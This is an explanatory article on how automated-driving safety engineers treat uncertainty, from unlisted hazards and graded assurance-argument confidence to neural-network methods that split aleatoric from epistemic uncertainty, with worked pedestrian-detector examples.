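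An outcome nobody has seen can still be given a probability if it has been listed as possible. Sensor 1 never missed a pedestrian, but its estimated miss rate is 1/1002 because "miss" was one of the listed outcomes from the start. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* gives an even rarer case, a tree that falls between the car and the vehicle ahead. The example assumes one reported tree fall on German highways in ten years and cautiously doubles the rate. The resulting risk of severe injury is 6 in 10 billion per hour of driving. This is 0.4% of the rate for human drivers in another of the paper's illustrative examples, and the engineers accept the risk without a countermeasure.

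They could do this calculation only because somebody had thought to consider trees. According to the framework, no known method of identifying hazards is guaranteed to be complete, so the estimate may omit risks from overlooked scenarios. BMW relies on field monitoring to catch such cases. For example, a team can examine every emergency stop by customers' cars and shut the system down on road sections with unexpected clusters of stops.

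The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) also distinguishes aleatory from epistemic uncertainty, but it uses a separate term, "conceptual uncertainty", for cases where analysts are not considering relevant variables. Czarnecki and Salay use that term for unclear definitions.

### Leaving room in advance

A Bayesian can answer that the analyst should never have given the list a total probability of 1. One solution is to reserve some probability for "anything else", as Gansch and Adee do with their "unknown" state. In the die example, the analyst might give the numbers 1 to 5 a total of 99% and leave 1% for any other result. The analyst can then still apply Bayes' rule when a six appears.

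The analyst still cannot calculate the average with the catch-all. The five listed numbers contribute 0.99 × 3 = 2.97, but the contribution of the remaining 1% depends on the unknown number on the missing face. A risk estimate has the same problem, because it depends on the harm that unlisted events cause as well as their frequency. The analyst can estimate that harm pessimistically by assuming that every unlisted event causes a severe injury.

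In principle, the frequency can be estimated from driving. BMW's framework estimates the rate of failures over time as (failures + 1) / hours. If a fleet drives without a single severe injury from an unlisted cause, the estimate falls to the framework's illustrative human rate of 1.5 in 10 million per hour only after about 6.7 million hours. Reaching 1% of that rate would take about 670 million hours. BMW avoids testing on this scale by analysing the sensors and other components separately, but this works only for scenarios that the engineers can describe. A catch-all covers the scenarios they can't describe, so basing it on evidence would again require testing on this scale.

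The other solution is a model with no fixed list of kinds. In the best-known example, the Dirichlet process, the probability that the next object belongs to a new kind is *α* / (*α* + *n*), where *n* is the number of objects seen so far and *α* reflects how much variety the analyst expects. After 1,000 objects, this probability is about 0.1% if *α* is 1 and about 1% if *α* is 10. The analyst can check the choice of *α* against data, since the model predicts about 7 kinds among the first 1,000 objects if *α* is 1 and about 47 if *α* is 10.

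This is better than guessing 0.1 for "unknown". But the model assumes that the order in which objects appear carries no information, which is false for traffic. A count from before e-scooters existed would have been a poor guide to the streets a decade later. The analyst also has to decide what counts as a new kind, and the formula does not predict how a detector would respond to one.

Both camps can therefore give an omission a probability, but they still disagree about what happens when someone discovers it. In the two-kind view, telling a developer about kangaroos for the first time adds knowledge, just as the car's measurement of its wheels does. Gansch and Adee would reply that the measurement narrows a range already in the model, whereas the kangaroo needs a new entry. The developers would also have to find out how often the detector misses kangaroos and what a collision does, which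 no earlier figure showed.

Proponents of a third kind of uncertainty are right that Bayes' rule can shift probability into or out of a catch-all category but cannot divide that category into kangaroos and fallen sofas unless the analyst has described them. It doesn't follow that leaving such objects out of the model creates a separate kind of uncertainty. The resulting uncertainty is epistemic if the term covers anything that more knowledge could reduce, but not if it covers only uncertainty about things already in the model.

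The practical question is whether the assurance argument needs separate evidence that developers have searched thoroughly for missing scenarios. An estimate that omits those scenarios cannot provide that evidence. BMW's framework names only two kinds of uncertainty, but it includes a systematic search for hazards and a plan for monitoring customers' cars.

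## The case for grading ignorance in the safety argument

Other safety engineers start from the assurance argument and ask how far to trust it. In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Simon Burton and B. Herd of the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems use "assurance uncertainty" to mean a lack of confidence in the argument. The doubt may concern the evidence, the reasoning, the safety claim, or whether the argument will still hold once traffic has changed. Burton and Herd grade these doubts because they can be slight or serious.

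They trace the doubts to three sources. The environment is complex and unpredictable. Observations of it are imperfect because sensors are noisy and have a limited field of view. The technical system interprets those observations with models that may be wrong. In machine learning, the first source corresponds to the range of inputs and the task, the second to the data, and the third to the trained model. In the example of the person in the lion costume, the developers may not know that people in costumes walk through the town, their recordings may include none, and they may be unable to predict how the network will respond to a large false head.

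Testing is also a form of observation. Engineers see how the system behaves in tests and have to infer how it will behave on the road.

### The safety contract

The argument needs a precise claim. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, writes it as a safety contract:

for every input *i*: *A*(*i*) ⇒ *G*(*i*, *M*(*i*))

Here *i* is an input such as a camera image, and *M*(*i*) is the system's output for it. *A* stands for the assumptions about the input, for example that the car is inside its ODD and the lens is clean. *G* stands for the guarantees that the output must satisfy whenever the assumptions hold. If the assumptions exclude snow, missing a pedestrian in a snowstorm doesn't violate the contract, but the engineers then need a separate argument that the car will not drive itself in snow.

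According to Burton, "Detect a pedestrian in the road" is too vague a guarantee because it doesn't specify what counts as a pedestrian, at what distance and how far hidden the system must detect one, or how many consecutive misses are tolerable. Suppose a detector running at 10 frames per second misses a pedestrian in 10 of 1,000 camera frames. The miss rate is 1% whether the misses are scattered or consecutive. The software can easily bridge scattered misses, but 10 consecutive misses leave the pedestrian off the object list for a full second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres.

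No realistic detector fulfils the contract for every input. Engineers therefore set an acceptance criterion *AC*, the lowest tolerable probability that the guarantees hold. If *P*(*i*) is the probability of meeting input *i* in the ODD, the system is acceptably safe when

(sum of *P*(*i*) over inputs where *A* and *G* both hold) / (sum of *P*(*i*) over inputs where *A* holds) ≥ *AC*

The fraction is the probability that the output is good enough, given that the assumptions hold. It weights each input by how often the car will meet it, so a failure in a common situation counts more than one in a rare situation.

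Nobody knows *P* for a public road. Engineers can only run the system on a finite set of test inputs and calculate an estimated failure rate:

λ = (test inputs where *A* holds and *G* fails) / (test inputs where *A* holds)

They then check whether 1 − λ ≥ *AC*. This check assumes that every test input is equally likely on the road, which Burton and Herd point out may be false. The engineers often cannot test the guarantees directly, so they measure properties such as robustness to sensor noise and assume that a system with those properties will keep its guarantees. The estimated failure rate can therefore differ from the actual one, and not knowing by how much is part of assurance uncertainty.

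### Four levels and four severities

Burton and Herd grade this ignorance by combining two existing scales. One comes from economics, where Dow's *Uncertainty about Uncertainty* (2012) orders uncertainty by how much it undermines a probability. Dow holds that probability is measurable only if people know the full range of possible outcomes and the structure that generates them. The table summarises the four levels that Burton and Herd use, with examples for a pedestrian detector.

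| Level | What is uncertain | How to express it | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An outcome that is random in reality | The variance of a random ("stochastic") term | Will the detector miss the next pedestrian, if its miss rate is known? |
| 2 | A belief based on the available evidence | A probability or a confidence interval | What is the miss rate, given the test results? |
| 3 | Whether the relevant evidence is complete | Subjective probabilities or evidence theory | Do the test scenes match those on the road? |
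| 4 | The structure of the system and its environment | At best a subjective ranking | Do the developers know which features of a scene cause misses? |

Each level concerns an assumption made at the level before it. A confidence interval at level 2 depends on the test scenes being a fair sample, which is a level 3 question. To judge whether the sample is fair, engineers have to know which features of a scene matter, which is a level 4 question.

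The other scale measures how difficult a judgement is. Bradley and Drechsler (2014), in *Types of Uncertainty*, distinguish four severities:

- **Certainty:** the answer is known.
- **Mild uncertainty:** there is enough information for a precise judgement, such as a probability.
- **Severe uncertainty:** there is enough only for a partial or imprecise judgement.
- **Ignorance:** there is too little for any judgement.

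Someone who has tossed a coin 1,000 times and found it fair can confidently give heads a probability of one half. If the coin were untested and might be biased, they would face severe uncertainty and could reasonably decline to name a single probability.

Severity can vary within each level. At level 2, for example, a wide confidence interval is worse than a narrow one. Burton and Herd consider an assurance argument highly trustworthy if the uncertainty about its assertions is only mild at all four levels.

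### A narrow interval around the wrong rate

A hypothetical pedestrian detector shows why they want all four. Its developers test it on 10,000 independent encounters with pedestrians, and their acceptance criterion is a detection rate of at least 99%.

| Light | Encounters tested | Misses | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 9,500 | 19 | 0.2% |
| Dusk | 500 | 25 | 5% |
| Total | 10,000 | 44 | 0.44% |

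The overall miss rate has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.32% to 0.59%, well below the permitted 1%. At levels 1 and 2, the uncertainty is mild and the detector passes.

But suppose that 30% of the car's encounters with pedestrians happen at dusk, compared with 5% in the tests. The miss rate on the road is then 0.7 × 0.2% + 0.3 × 5% = 1.64%, nearly four times the measured rate, and the detector fails. More testing with the same mix of scenes would not reveal this. With 100,000 encounters and the same miss rates, the interval would narrow to about 0.40% to 0.48%, so the developers would be more confident in a figure that is wrong for this road.

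If they knew how often the car drives at dusk, they could reweight the results, as the acceptance condition requires. The detector passes if dusk accounts for less than about one encounter in six. The argument therefore depends on dusk's share of encounters, which the detector's tests cannot measure. A traffic count from one week in June would be weak evidence for a car that also drives in December, and that weakness belongs to level 3.

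At level 4, the developers may not know that light is the wrong thing to count, or only one of several. Suppose that 10 of the 500 people at dusk wore reflective strips and the detector missed 5 of them, while it missed 20 of the other 490. On a street with roadworks, where a fifth of the people wear such strips, it would miss about 13% of pedestrians at dusk. The developers would still expect 5%, because they had no reason to record clothing. (The IIHS tests of automatic braking suggest that this particular omission is realistic.)

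Discovering the cause also creates a new problem at level 2, because five misses among 10 people are consistent with a true miss rate from about 19% to 81%. The developers now know more about the detector but are much less confident in their estimate of its miss rate.

Burton concludes in his seminar slides on the paper that a gap between estimated and actual risk is inevitable for any non-trivial system. Engineers have to compensate for it with conservative assurance methods or with safety measures elsewhere in the car.

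### Where the three kinds fit

Burton and Herd place ontological uncertainty at level 4, where the uncertainty is severe or amounts to ignorance. They do not assign levels to the other two kinds, but aleatoric uncertainty fits level 1 fairly well. Epistemic uncertainty covers level 2, level 3 and the milder part of level 4. The small number of wheelchair users in the night recordings is a level 2 problem, and the unknown share of dusk driving is a level 3 problem.

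The scales suit cases in which people learn about an omission gradually. Developers who have never considered animals that hop are ignorant of the problem. Once a colleague mentions kangaroos, they can make an imprecise judgement that the detector may detect them poorly. After studying recordings, they may understand why this happens and need only estimate how often. Gansch and Adee admit that their boundary between epistemic and ontological uncertainty is blurred, but a graded scale doesn't require a sharp boundary.

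Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, use a coarser version. They call uncertainty "statistical" if engineers can express it as probabilities or beliefs, and "scenario" if engineers can describe a plausible situation but have no statistics for it. A costume that somebody has thought of but nobody has recorded is a scenario uncertainty. They use "ontological" as Gansch and Adee do.

However, grading ignorance by severity still leaves a case for dividing it into kinds. Bradley and Drechsler treat severity as only one dimension of uncertainty. They also classify uncertainty by what it is about, and they treat not knowing which states are possible as different in kind from not knowing which possible state is the actual one. They argue that converting one kind of uncertainty into another always makes it more severe. Gansch and Adee's "unknown" state is an example, since it turns the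 question of what else might be on the road into a probability that they can only guess.

Burton and Herd adopt only the severity scale from this classification. But their level 2 concerns the precision of an estimate, while level 4 concerns missing structure, which greater precision cannot supply. In practice, their scheme therefore keeps much of Gansch and Adee's distinction and adds degrees to it.

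Burton and Herd call the extreme end of level 4 "unmanageable" uncertainty, a term they take from Schleiss, Carella and Kurzidem's *Towards Continuous Safety Assurance for Autonomous Systems* (2022). Uncertainty is unmanageable for a system that lacks the knowledge or observations to deal with it, so somebody with other knowledge has to resolve it. For example, if a car's sensors record nothing where a person is standing, the car cannot find the error in its own data, but a passer-by can see the person. Schleiss and colleagues doubt that developers can list every uncertainty at design time, so they propose run-time monitoring that would let a system recognise its exposure to an unknown hazard, react at once and prompt a redesign. Such monitoring can work only for hazards that leave some trace in what the system observes.

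### Grading the claims about a pedestrian detector

An assurance argument consists of many claims, some much weaker than others. Burton and Herd adopt an existing method that separates the argument that a system is safe from the argument for trusting that conclusion. Engineers have to justify the assumptions, evidence or reasoning at chosen points in the safety argument. Burton and Herd apply this method to a neural network that recognises pedestrians.

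The weakest claim is that the developers have defined the range of inputs well enough. They can describe pedestrians and their surroundings only in words, so Burton and Herd see potential for severe uncertainty and possibly ignorance at level 4. The claim that the safety requirements are complete is subject to level 3 uncertainty, because the properties engineers measure may not be the ones that prevent accidents. Claims about detecting unfamiliar inputs are subject to uncertainty at levels 3 and 4, since such inputs are rare and hard to define.

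One proposed remedy is to require the system to detect every obstacle, human or not. The developers would then no longer need a complete definition of a pedestrian, and the lion costume would matter less. But the planner still needs the object's class, and "obstacle" needs a definition too, or the car may brake for a drifting plastic bag.

Another remedy is to restrict where the system operates, then relax the restrictions as evidence accumulates. Burton and Herd think a convincing argument may be possible for a well-understood system in an uncertain environment, or for an opaque network with a simple, well-defined task. Where the environment, the task and the system are all highly uncertain, they consider a convincing argument "not conceivable" with the methods available in 2023. A neural network that has to recognise every pedestrian in city traffic comes close to this last case, while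 BMW's traffic-jam system has a much easier environment.

Burton has since looked for ways to strengthen level 4 claims. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) recommend causal models of the environment and the system. They expect these models to support testing and more rigorous statements about whether the safety requirements are complete and consistent. In the example above, a causal model might link dusk and reflective strips to poor images, and poor images to misses. Reviewers could then see which causes the developers had considered and ask about others. The model would still omit any cause that nobody had thought of, and Burton and colleagues accept that some assurance uncertainty will remain. They want repeated reassessment to show how strong the safety claims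 are.

*What's Really Different with AI?*, a position paper by Marcus Nolte and colleagues, uses the three sources but not the levels. It aims to separate the problems any automated vehicle faces on an open road from those specific to machine learning. Defining the range of inputs is a general problem, since a conventional program would also need to allow for a pedestrian hidden between parked cars. The quality of the training data and the behaviour of the trained model are specific to machine learning. This distinction can keep engineers from blaming the network for a gap in the specification.

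Nolte and colleagues also replace "assurance uncertainty" with "residual risk" in Burton and Herd's diagram, citing the standard ISO 31000, which defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. But this blurs the difference between how dangerous a system is and how much its developers should trust their safety argument. The detector in the example misses 1.64% of pedestrians on the road whether or not its developers know it. A better traffic count would change how much they should trust their argument, but it would not make any pedestrian safer, at least until they acted on it.

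### Who decides the grade?

An obvious objection is that the grades are themselves expert judgements. Burton and Herd make a similar complaint about methods that calculate a single confidence score for a whole argument, because the scores depend on inputs that are uncertain and subjective. Their own grades avoid false precision, but somebody still has to choose them. (*CUBICS* (2026) goes back to numbers and expresses the contract's assumptions and guarantees in Subjective Logic, a calculus for beliefs based on incomplete evidence.)

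The choices are not always clear, even to the people who made the scheme. In the seminar slides, dated the day the paper appeared, Burton treats doubt about what counts as a pedestrian as a problem with the argument's assumptions, while the paper's table lists it as a problem with the evidence. Both give it the same grade, but that grade, "severe" and "possibly ignorance", covers half of the severity scale.

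The objection does not apply equally to all levels. Engineers can calculate a confidence interval at level 2, and at level 3 they can at least compare the test scenes with traffic counts. Level 4, which includes unknown objects and scenes, relies almost entirely on judgement. A team that has never thought of reflective clothing has no particular reason to grade its own description of the road poorly. Gansch and Adee's unknown state has the same weakness.

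Burton and Herd have a partial defence, because an assessor can grade a claim without naming what is missing from it. If test drivers still report a new kind of scene every week, the assessor can reject the claim that the developers understand the road. Other assessors can dispute that verdict by pointing to the same reports. The verdict is still a judgement, but it is easier to challenge than a bare probability of 0.1.

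The scheme is less helpful for comparing arguments, although comparison was one of Burton and Herd's reasons for grading them. It has no rule for ranking severe uncertainty about the share of dusk driving against severe uncertainty about the causes of misses. An argument with either problem fails their standard, which requires mild uncertainty at every level, and any argument for driving in open city traffic would probably fail it too.

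Burton and Herd's paper is theoretical, and they leave applying the framework to a range of cases for future work. They do not report whether independent assessors would give the same argument the same grades, or whether claims with poor grades fail more often once the cars are on the road. Having several assessors grade a single assurance argument could answer the first question, but the second would take years of field data.

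## Whether a network can tell epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty

Burton and Herd rely on people to grade how little the developers know. A neural network can also calculate an uncertainty for each object it detects, many times a second. Several methods label one number per object aleatoric and another epistemic. If the labels were accurate, engineers could respond to a high epistemic number by collecting more training data, and to a high aleatoric number by fitting a better sensor or making the car drive more cautiously.

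### A number for randomness

To estimate aleatoric uncertainty, engineers have the network predict a distribution of answers. An ordinary network already does this for an object's class, because its last step converts raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training penalises the network by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the labelled class. If people have labelled half of a set of near-identical images "pedestrian" and the other half "rider", the average penalty is lowest when the network outputs 0.5 for each. *Ambiguous Annotations* (2024) shows how such images arise. Its labelling rule counts a person with a bicycle as a pedestrian if at least one foot is on the ground, which can be hard to see in a poor image.

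For an object's position, the network outputs a best estimate μ and a variance σ², which describes how far μ is likely to be from the true position *y*. Training then minimises this loss:

(*y* − μ)² / (2σ²) + (log σ²) / 2

A large error adds less to the loss if the network also predicted a large variance, but the logarithm penalises predicting a large variance everywhere. If the estimate is off by 0.5 metres, the loss is about −0.19 when σ is 0.5 metres, 10.2 when σ is 0.1 metres and 0.72 when σ is 2 metres. The network therefore minimises its loss by matching σ to the usual size of its errors, and nobody has to label any image with an uncertainty.

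There is some evidence that these variances depend on the right things. Di Feng, Ali Harakeh and colleagues examined cars in KITTI, a public driving dataset, for *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*. In camera images, the variance of a car's box rose with how much of the car was hidden (a correlation of 0.49) but hardly with its distance (0.09). With lidar, the variance had a correlation of 0.55 with distance and 0.13 with how much of the car was hidden. This makes physical sense, because lidar points thin out with distance, while an object partly hidden behind another is hard to locate in a camera image.

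### Disagreement as a sign of missing knowledge

Different sets of weights that fit the training data may disagree about an unfamiliar object, such as the motorised tricycle. Engineers can measure this disagreement with an ensemble, which is several copies of the network trained from different random starting weights and with the training images in different orders. Five networks are usually enough, according to Feng and colleagues.

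Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble with one network. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Engineers leave it on afterwards and run the same image through the network 10 to 50 times, so each run uses a slightly different version of it.

Both methods are slow. On the graphics card that Feng and colleagues used, the ordinary detector processed 22 frames per second. Learned variances reduced this to 15, ensembles of five to 3 to 6, and ten runs with dropout to 2.2 to 2.6. A car at 50 km/h travels 0.6 metres between frames at 22 frames per second and 5.3 metres at 2.6. Hardware has improved since, but *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) still calls the computation such methods require unattractive for a self-driving car.

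Researchers have therefore looked for a measure of epistemic uncertainty that needs only one run of the network. In evidential deep learning, the network outputs an amount of evidence for each class, which works like a count. Counts of 50 for "pedestrian" and 50 for "not a pedestrian" give a probability of 0.5, and so do counts of 1 and 1, but the larger counts indicate much more confidence in that probability. The counts define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible probabilities. With counts of 1 and 1, every probability is equally likely, which was also the starting point of BMW's formula for miss rates. BMW's engineers counted real encounters, however, whereas the counts in evidential deep learning are just another output of the network.

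Other single-run methods measure how far an object is from the training data. Before a network classifies an image, it converts the image into a list of numbers called features. The Mahalanobis method fits bell-shaped clusters to the features of the training images and measures how far a new image's features lie from them. This fails if the network gives an unfamiliar object, such as a person in a lion costume, the same features as a familiar one, such as a dog. No later calculation can then separate the two. Some researchers reduce this problem with spectral normalisation, a constraint on the network's layers that helps preserve the distances between inputs.

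### How to split one bit

When a method produces several predictions for one object, researchers usually split the uncertainty using entropy, which measures how unpredictable an answer is. If *p* is the probability of a pedestrian, the entropy in bits is

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

This is 0 if the answer is certain and 1 if the odds are even. The entropy of the average prediction is the total uncertainty, and it splits exactly into two parts:

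entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the predictions + mutual information

The average entropy measures how uncertain the individual networks' predictions are, so researchers label it aleatoric. The mutual information is zero when the networks' predictions match and grows as they diverge, so researchers label it epistemic. The table shows three cases for an ensemble of ten networks.

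| Probability of "pedestrian" | Total | Average entropy ("aleatoric") | Mutual information ("epistemic") |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten give 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Five give 0.99, five give 0.01 | 1 bit | 0.08 bits | 0.92 bits |
| All ten give 0.01 | 0.08 bits | 0.08 bits | 0 |

If all ten networks give 0.5, the object might be a blurred figure with a bicycle, and more images of blurred figures would not help identify it. If the networks split into two groups that confidently disagree, the training images evidently didn't determine the answer, and labelled images of similar objects probably would. The average prediction is 0.5 in both cases, so a motion planner that receives only the average cannot distinguish them. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) quotes a comparison with weather forecasters, who can be very certain that the chance of rain is 50% or very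 unsure about an estimate of 20%.

Suppose the bottom row describes the person in the lion costume. Every network wrongly gives a 99% probability that this is not a pedestrian, yet the total uncertainty is only 0.08 bits and none of it is epistemic. The numbers would be the same if the object were a dog. The networks agree because they were all trained on the same images, in which nothing with fur and a muzzle was a person. Adding more networks would not help, because they would be trained on those images too.

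The same formula works for evidential outputs. Counts of 50 and 50 give 0.99 bits of aleatoric and 0.01 bits of epistemic uncertainty, while counts of 1 and 1, which represent complete ignorance, give 0.72 and 0.28. This epistemic value of 0.28 bits is much lower than the divided ensemble's 0.92, so engineers cannot simply reuse one method's warning threshold for another.

### Do the two numbers rise and fall together?

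If each number measured its own source of uncertainty, an ambiguous but familiar image would have a high aleatoric number and a low epistemic one. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested this in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, using 19 methods on two collections of labelled photographs, ImageNet and the much smaller CIFAR-10, neither of which is about driving. The entropy formula applies to twelve of the methods, because they produce several predictions or a distribution over predictions.

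The rank correlation between a method's aleatoric and epistemic estimates is 1 if both put the images in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. It was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods on ImageNet and at least 0.93 for eleven of them on CIFAR-10, so an image with a high aleatoric estimate almost always had a high epistemic estimate too.

Some of this correlation is real. Ambiguous photographs are relatively rare in ImageNet, so the networks have less training data for the images that are hard to label. But Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45.

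Simple arithmetic may explain some of the rest. Networks calculate raw scores and then convert them to probabilities. Suppose two networks have raw scores that differ by 2. If their probabilities are 0.269 and 0.731, the aleatoric part is 0.84 bits and the epistemic part is 0.16 bits. If both networks are more confident, the same difference in raw scores gives probabilities of 0.953 and 0.993, and the two parts drop to 0.17 and 0.01 bits.

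Mucsányi and colleagues also estimated the two uncertainties without the entropy formula, using the Mahalanobis distance for epistemic uncertainty and the class probabilities of an ordinary network for aleatoric uncertainty. The rank correlation between the two estimates was only 0.15. The distance was the best of all their methods at recognising corrupted photographs and was unrelated to how much human labellers disagreed, both desirable in an epistemic estimate. However, the researchers had tuned it on corruptions of the same strength as those in the test, and its lead disappeared when they made the corruptions stronger.

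### A test with known answers

Nobody knows the true epistemic uncertainty about a photograph, so a high correlation between the two estimates cannot show which one is wrong. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, including Mucsányi (2026), avoided this problem by using partly artificial data. They took the inputs from 13 real datasets, such as chemical measurements of wine, and generated the answers from random functions with known noise. They could then calculate what an ideal learner would still not know after seeing the training data. By varying the functions, the noise and the coverage of the data, they created 312 tasks, on which they tested 17 methods.

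Across the methods, the rank correlation between estimated and true aleatoric uncertainty ranged from 0.42 to 0.86. For epistemic uncertainty it was lower, from 0.16 to 0.69. Two methods based on Gaussian processes, statistical models whose uncertainty grows away from their data, did best on both. The evidential network was among the worst at estimating epistemic uncertainty.

The aleatoric and epistemic estimates were also less correlated than in the earlier benchmark. When Wizgall and colleagues defined epistemic uncertainty as the spread of the functions that still fit the data, the true aleatoric and epistemic values had a correlation of 0.42. The correlation between the estimates was fairly close to this for the ensemble (0.36) and for dropout (0.50). But it was 1.00 for one method based on decision trees, so that method's second estimate added nothing to the ranking.

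The two benchmarks don't necessarily contradict each other. Wizgall and colleagues had the methods predict quantities, and a network can output a large variance alongside any value. Mucsányi and colleagues tested the prediction of classes, whose probabilities must add up to 1. A pedestrian detector predicts both quantities and classes, so its position estimates might separate the two kinds of uncertainty better than its class probabilities do, though neither benchmark tested this on a detector.

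Wizgall and colleagues prefer a broader definition of epistemic uncertainty that includes the predictor's error. Suppose the data are consistent with a pedestrian about 20 metres away, with a variance of 1 m², but the network predicts 23 metres. The epistemic uncertainty is then 1 + 3² = 10 m², 9 m² of which comes from the prediction error. If every member of an ensemble predicts about 23 metres, their disagreement is close to zero. All 17 methods tracked the variance better than this broader quantity, so they tended to miss shared errors like the one about the lion costume.

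Low entanglement did not guarantee accurate estimates either, since the methods with the least excess correlation were not the ones closest to the truth. *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* (2025) reports a correlation of just 0.048 between its aleatoric and epistemic estimates, measured on 2,878 detections in a video from MOT17, a pedestrian-tracking benchmark. Other combinations of video and detector gave similarly low values. These low correlations do not show that the epistemic estimate is accurate, because a random number would also be uncorrelated with the aleatoric estimate. The aleatoric estimate has separate support, since it was higher for less accurate boxes.

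The evidence for its epistemic number is weaker. The number fell from 0.57 to 0.24 as the detector grew, and the paper takes this as a sign that the number reflects the detector's limits. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) warns of "epistemic collapse", in which the epistemic number vanishes as networks grow. The larger detectors may have fewer gaps in what they have learned, or the number may have become a worse measure of those gaps. Only a test on objects the detectors are known to handle badly could show which explanation is right.

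### Estimating what more data would do

Freddie Bickford Smith and colleagues raise a more basic problem in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*. Aleatoric uncertainty is supposed to be what would remain after unlimited data, but engineers calculate it from networks trained on limited data, so their figure is an estimate and can be badly wrong.

For example, the entropy formula classifies 0.72 of the evidential network's 1 bit of uncertainty as irreducible when its counts are 1 and 1. But if every object of this sort is in fact a pedestrian, the network would become certain after enough labelled examples, so the whole bit is reducible and the true aleatoric uncertainty is zero. Bickford Smith and colleagues found large errors of this kind in simple models for which they could calculate the effect of unlimited data. The errors shrank as they increased the number of observations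 from 1 to 1,000. The split is therefore least reliable when data is scarce, which is when engineers would most like to know whether to collect more.

The split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty also depends on the chosen model, as Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen argued about buildings. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) therefore calls it a modelling convention. Two detectors can divide the uncertainty about one pedestrian differently even if both calculate it correctly.

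### Calibration on road scenes

Engineers can check whether a network's probabilities are well calibrated without deciding which kind of uncertainty they reflect. A detector is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the objects it assigns to a class with probability 0.8 belong to that class.

Feng and colleagues trained detectors on about 70,000 frames from the driving dataset BDD, then tested them on other BDD frames and on two new datasets, KITTI and Lyft. The ordinary detector's average precision, a standard accuracy score, for cars and people was 41% on BDD, 37% on KITTI and 5% on Lyft. Its class probabilities were less well calibrated on KITTI and Lyft than on BDD, by similar amounts. An engineer could not have told from the calibration error alone that the detector still worked on KITTI but had nearly stopped working on Lyft.

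Ensembles raised average precision slightly, but their uncertainty estimates were only about as good as those of a single network with learned variances. Dropout made the estimates somewhat worse. Feng and colleagues concluded that the epistemic methods available in 2020 did not justify the extra computation. They suggested that the large amount of training data may have left little epistemic uncertainty. This is plausible for BDD but harder to believe for Lyft, where the detectors plainly lacked relevant knowledge.

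The position variances also did little to separate false detections from correct ones. For every method except BayesOD, even the best possible variance threshold would have been wrong nearly half the time. BayesOD merges overlapping boxes statistically instead of keeping only the one with the highest score.

This sort of test also leaves out the objects a detector misses. A detector attaches probabilities and variances only to the boxes it reports, so a pedestrian it misses gets no uncertainty estimate. Segmentation networks partly avoid this because they assign a class to every pixel. *U-SEG* (Smith and Ferrie, 2026) compared 39 set-ups for estimating uncertainty on the real street scenes of Cityscapes and the simulated scenes of VIPER. The set-ups included dropout, altered copies of the image, earlier video frames and combinations of these. The paper used them to find faulty predictions,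 detect added objects and improve calibration.

Results ranged from around 75% better than the best result from a single ordinary run to 100% worse, though the latter was an outlier. No combination of dataset and network improved reliably. When Smith and Ferrie trained a network on one dataset and tested it on the other, absolute performance collapsed, even where the extra runs still gave a relative advantage. They advise engineers to validate any such method under the conditions where it will be used.

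### The case for imperfect numbers

Defenders of these estimates can reply that they are useful even if they are labelled as the wrong kind of uncertainty. In the ImageNet tests, Mucsányi and colleagues found that nearly all the methods were good at giving wrong predictions a higher uncertainty than correct ones. The methods did this about as well even when the researchers corrupted the photographs until accuracy fell below 25%. On CIFAR-10, the ranking deteriorated along with the accuracy, so the result may depend on having a large and varied training set. However, most methods were no better at ranking errors than the class probabilities of an ordinary network, which is a reason to use uncertainty but not to compute two kinds of it.

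Bickford Smith and colleagues show that mutual information is better than total entropy for choosing which images people should label next, even in cases where total entropy better estimates how much uncertainty unlimited data would remove. They think this is because the choice depends on what the network would learn in the short run from the next few images.

A car may not need to know the source of its uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles* (Manchingal, Amaritei and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that recognises the next bend from traffic cones for a racing car. The classifier assigns belief mass to sets such as "medium left or hard left", much as Gansch and Adee did with "car/pedestrian", and the car slows down when the entropy is high. It classified 76% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 68% for a standard network and 57% for a Bayesian one. Its entropy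 was clearly higher on 268 images with fallen cones, randomly placed cones or confusing turns than on ordinary images. Fallen cones could be ambiguous, unfamiliar or both, but slowing down is sensible in every case. However, the ordinary test set had only 184 images, and a track marked with cones is much simpler than a street.

Ranking is less useful for estimating how many errors there are. Suppose 100 of a detector's 10,000 detections are wrong, and 80 of these are among the 500 most uncertain. Reviewers who check those 500 find 80% of the errors by checking 5% of the detections. They will not learn about the other 20 errors unless they also check a random sample of the remaining 9,500 detections, which look safe. Shared errors, which produce no disagreement, are especially likely to be among the 9,500.

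### What a safety analyst can infer

High values are generally more informative than low ones, as the table shows.

| Reported number | What a high value suggests | What a low value can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Average entropy of the class probabilities | The object is unclear in the sensor data, or people labelled similar images differently | A confident error that all the networks share |
| Learned variance of the position | Position errors were large in similar training scenes, for instance with distant or hidden objects | A scene unlike any in the training data |
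| Mutual information | The training data did not settle the answer, so labelled examples may help | A gap in the data that every network shares |
| Distance in feature space | The object differs from the training images in ways that the network's features capture | An unfamiliar object with familiar features |
| Calibration error | The probabilities do not match the observed frequencies | Missed objects, or poor calibration in other conditions |

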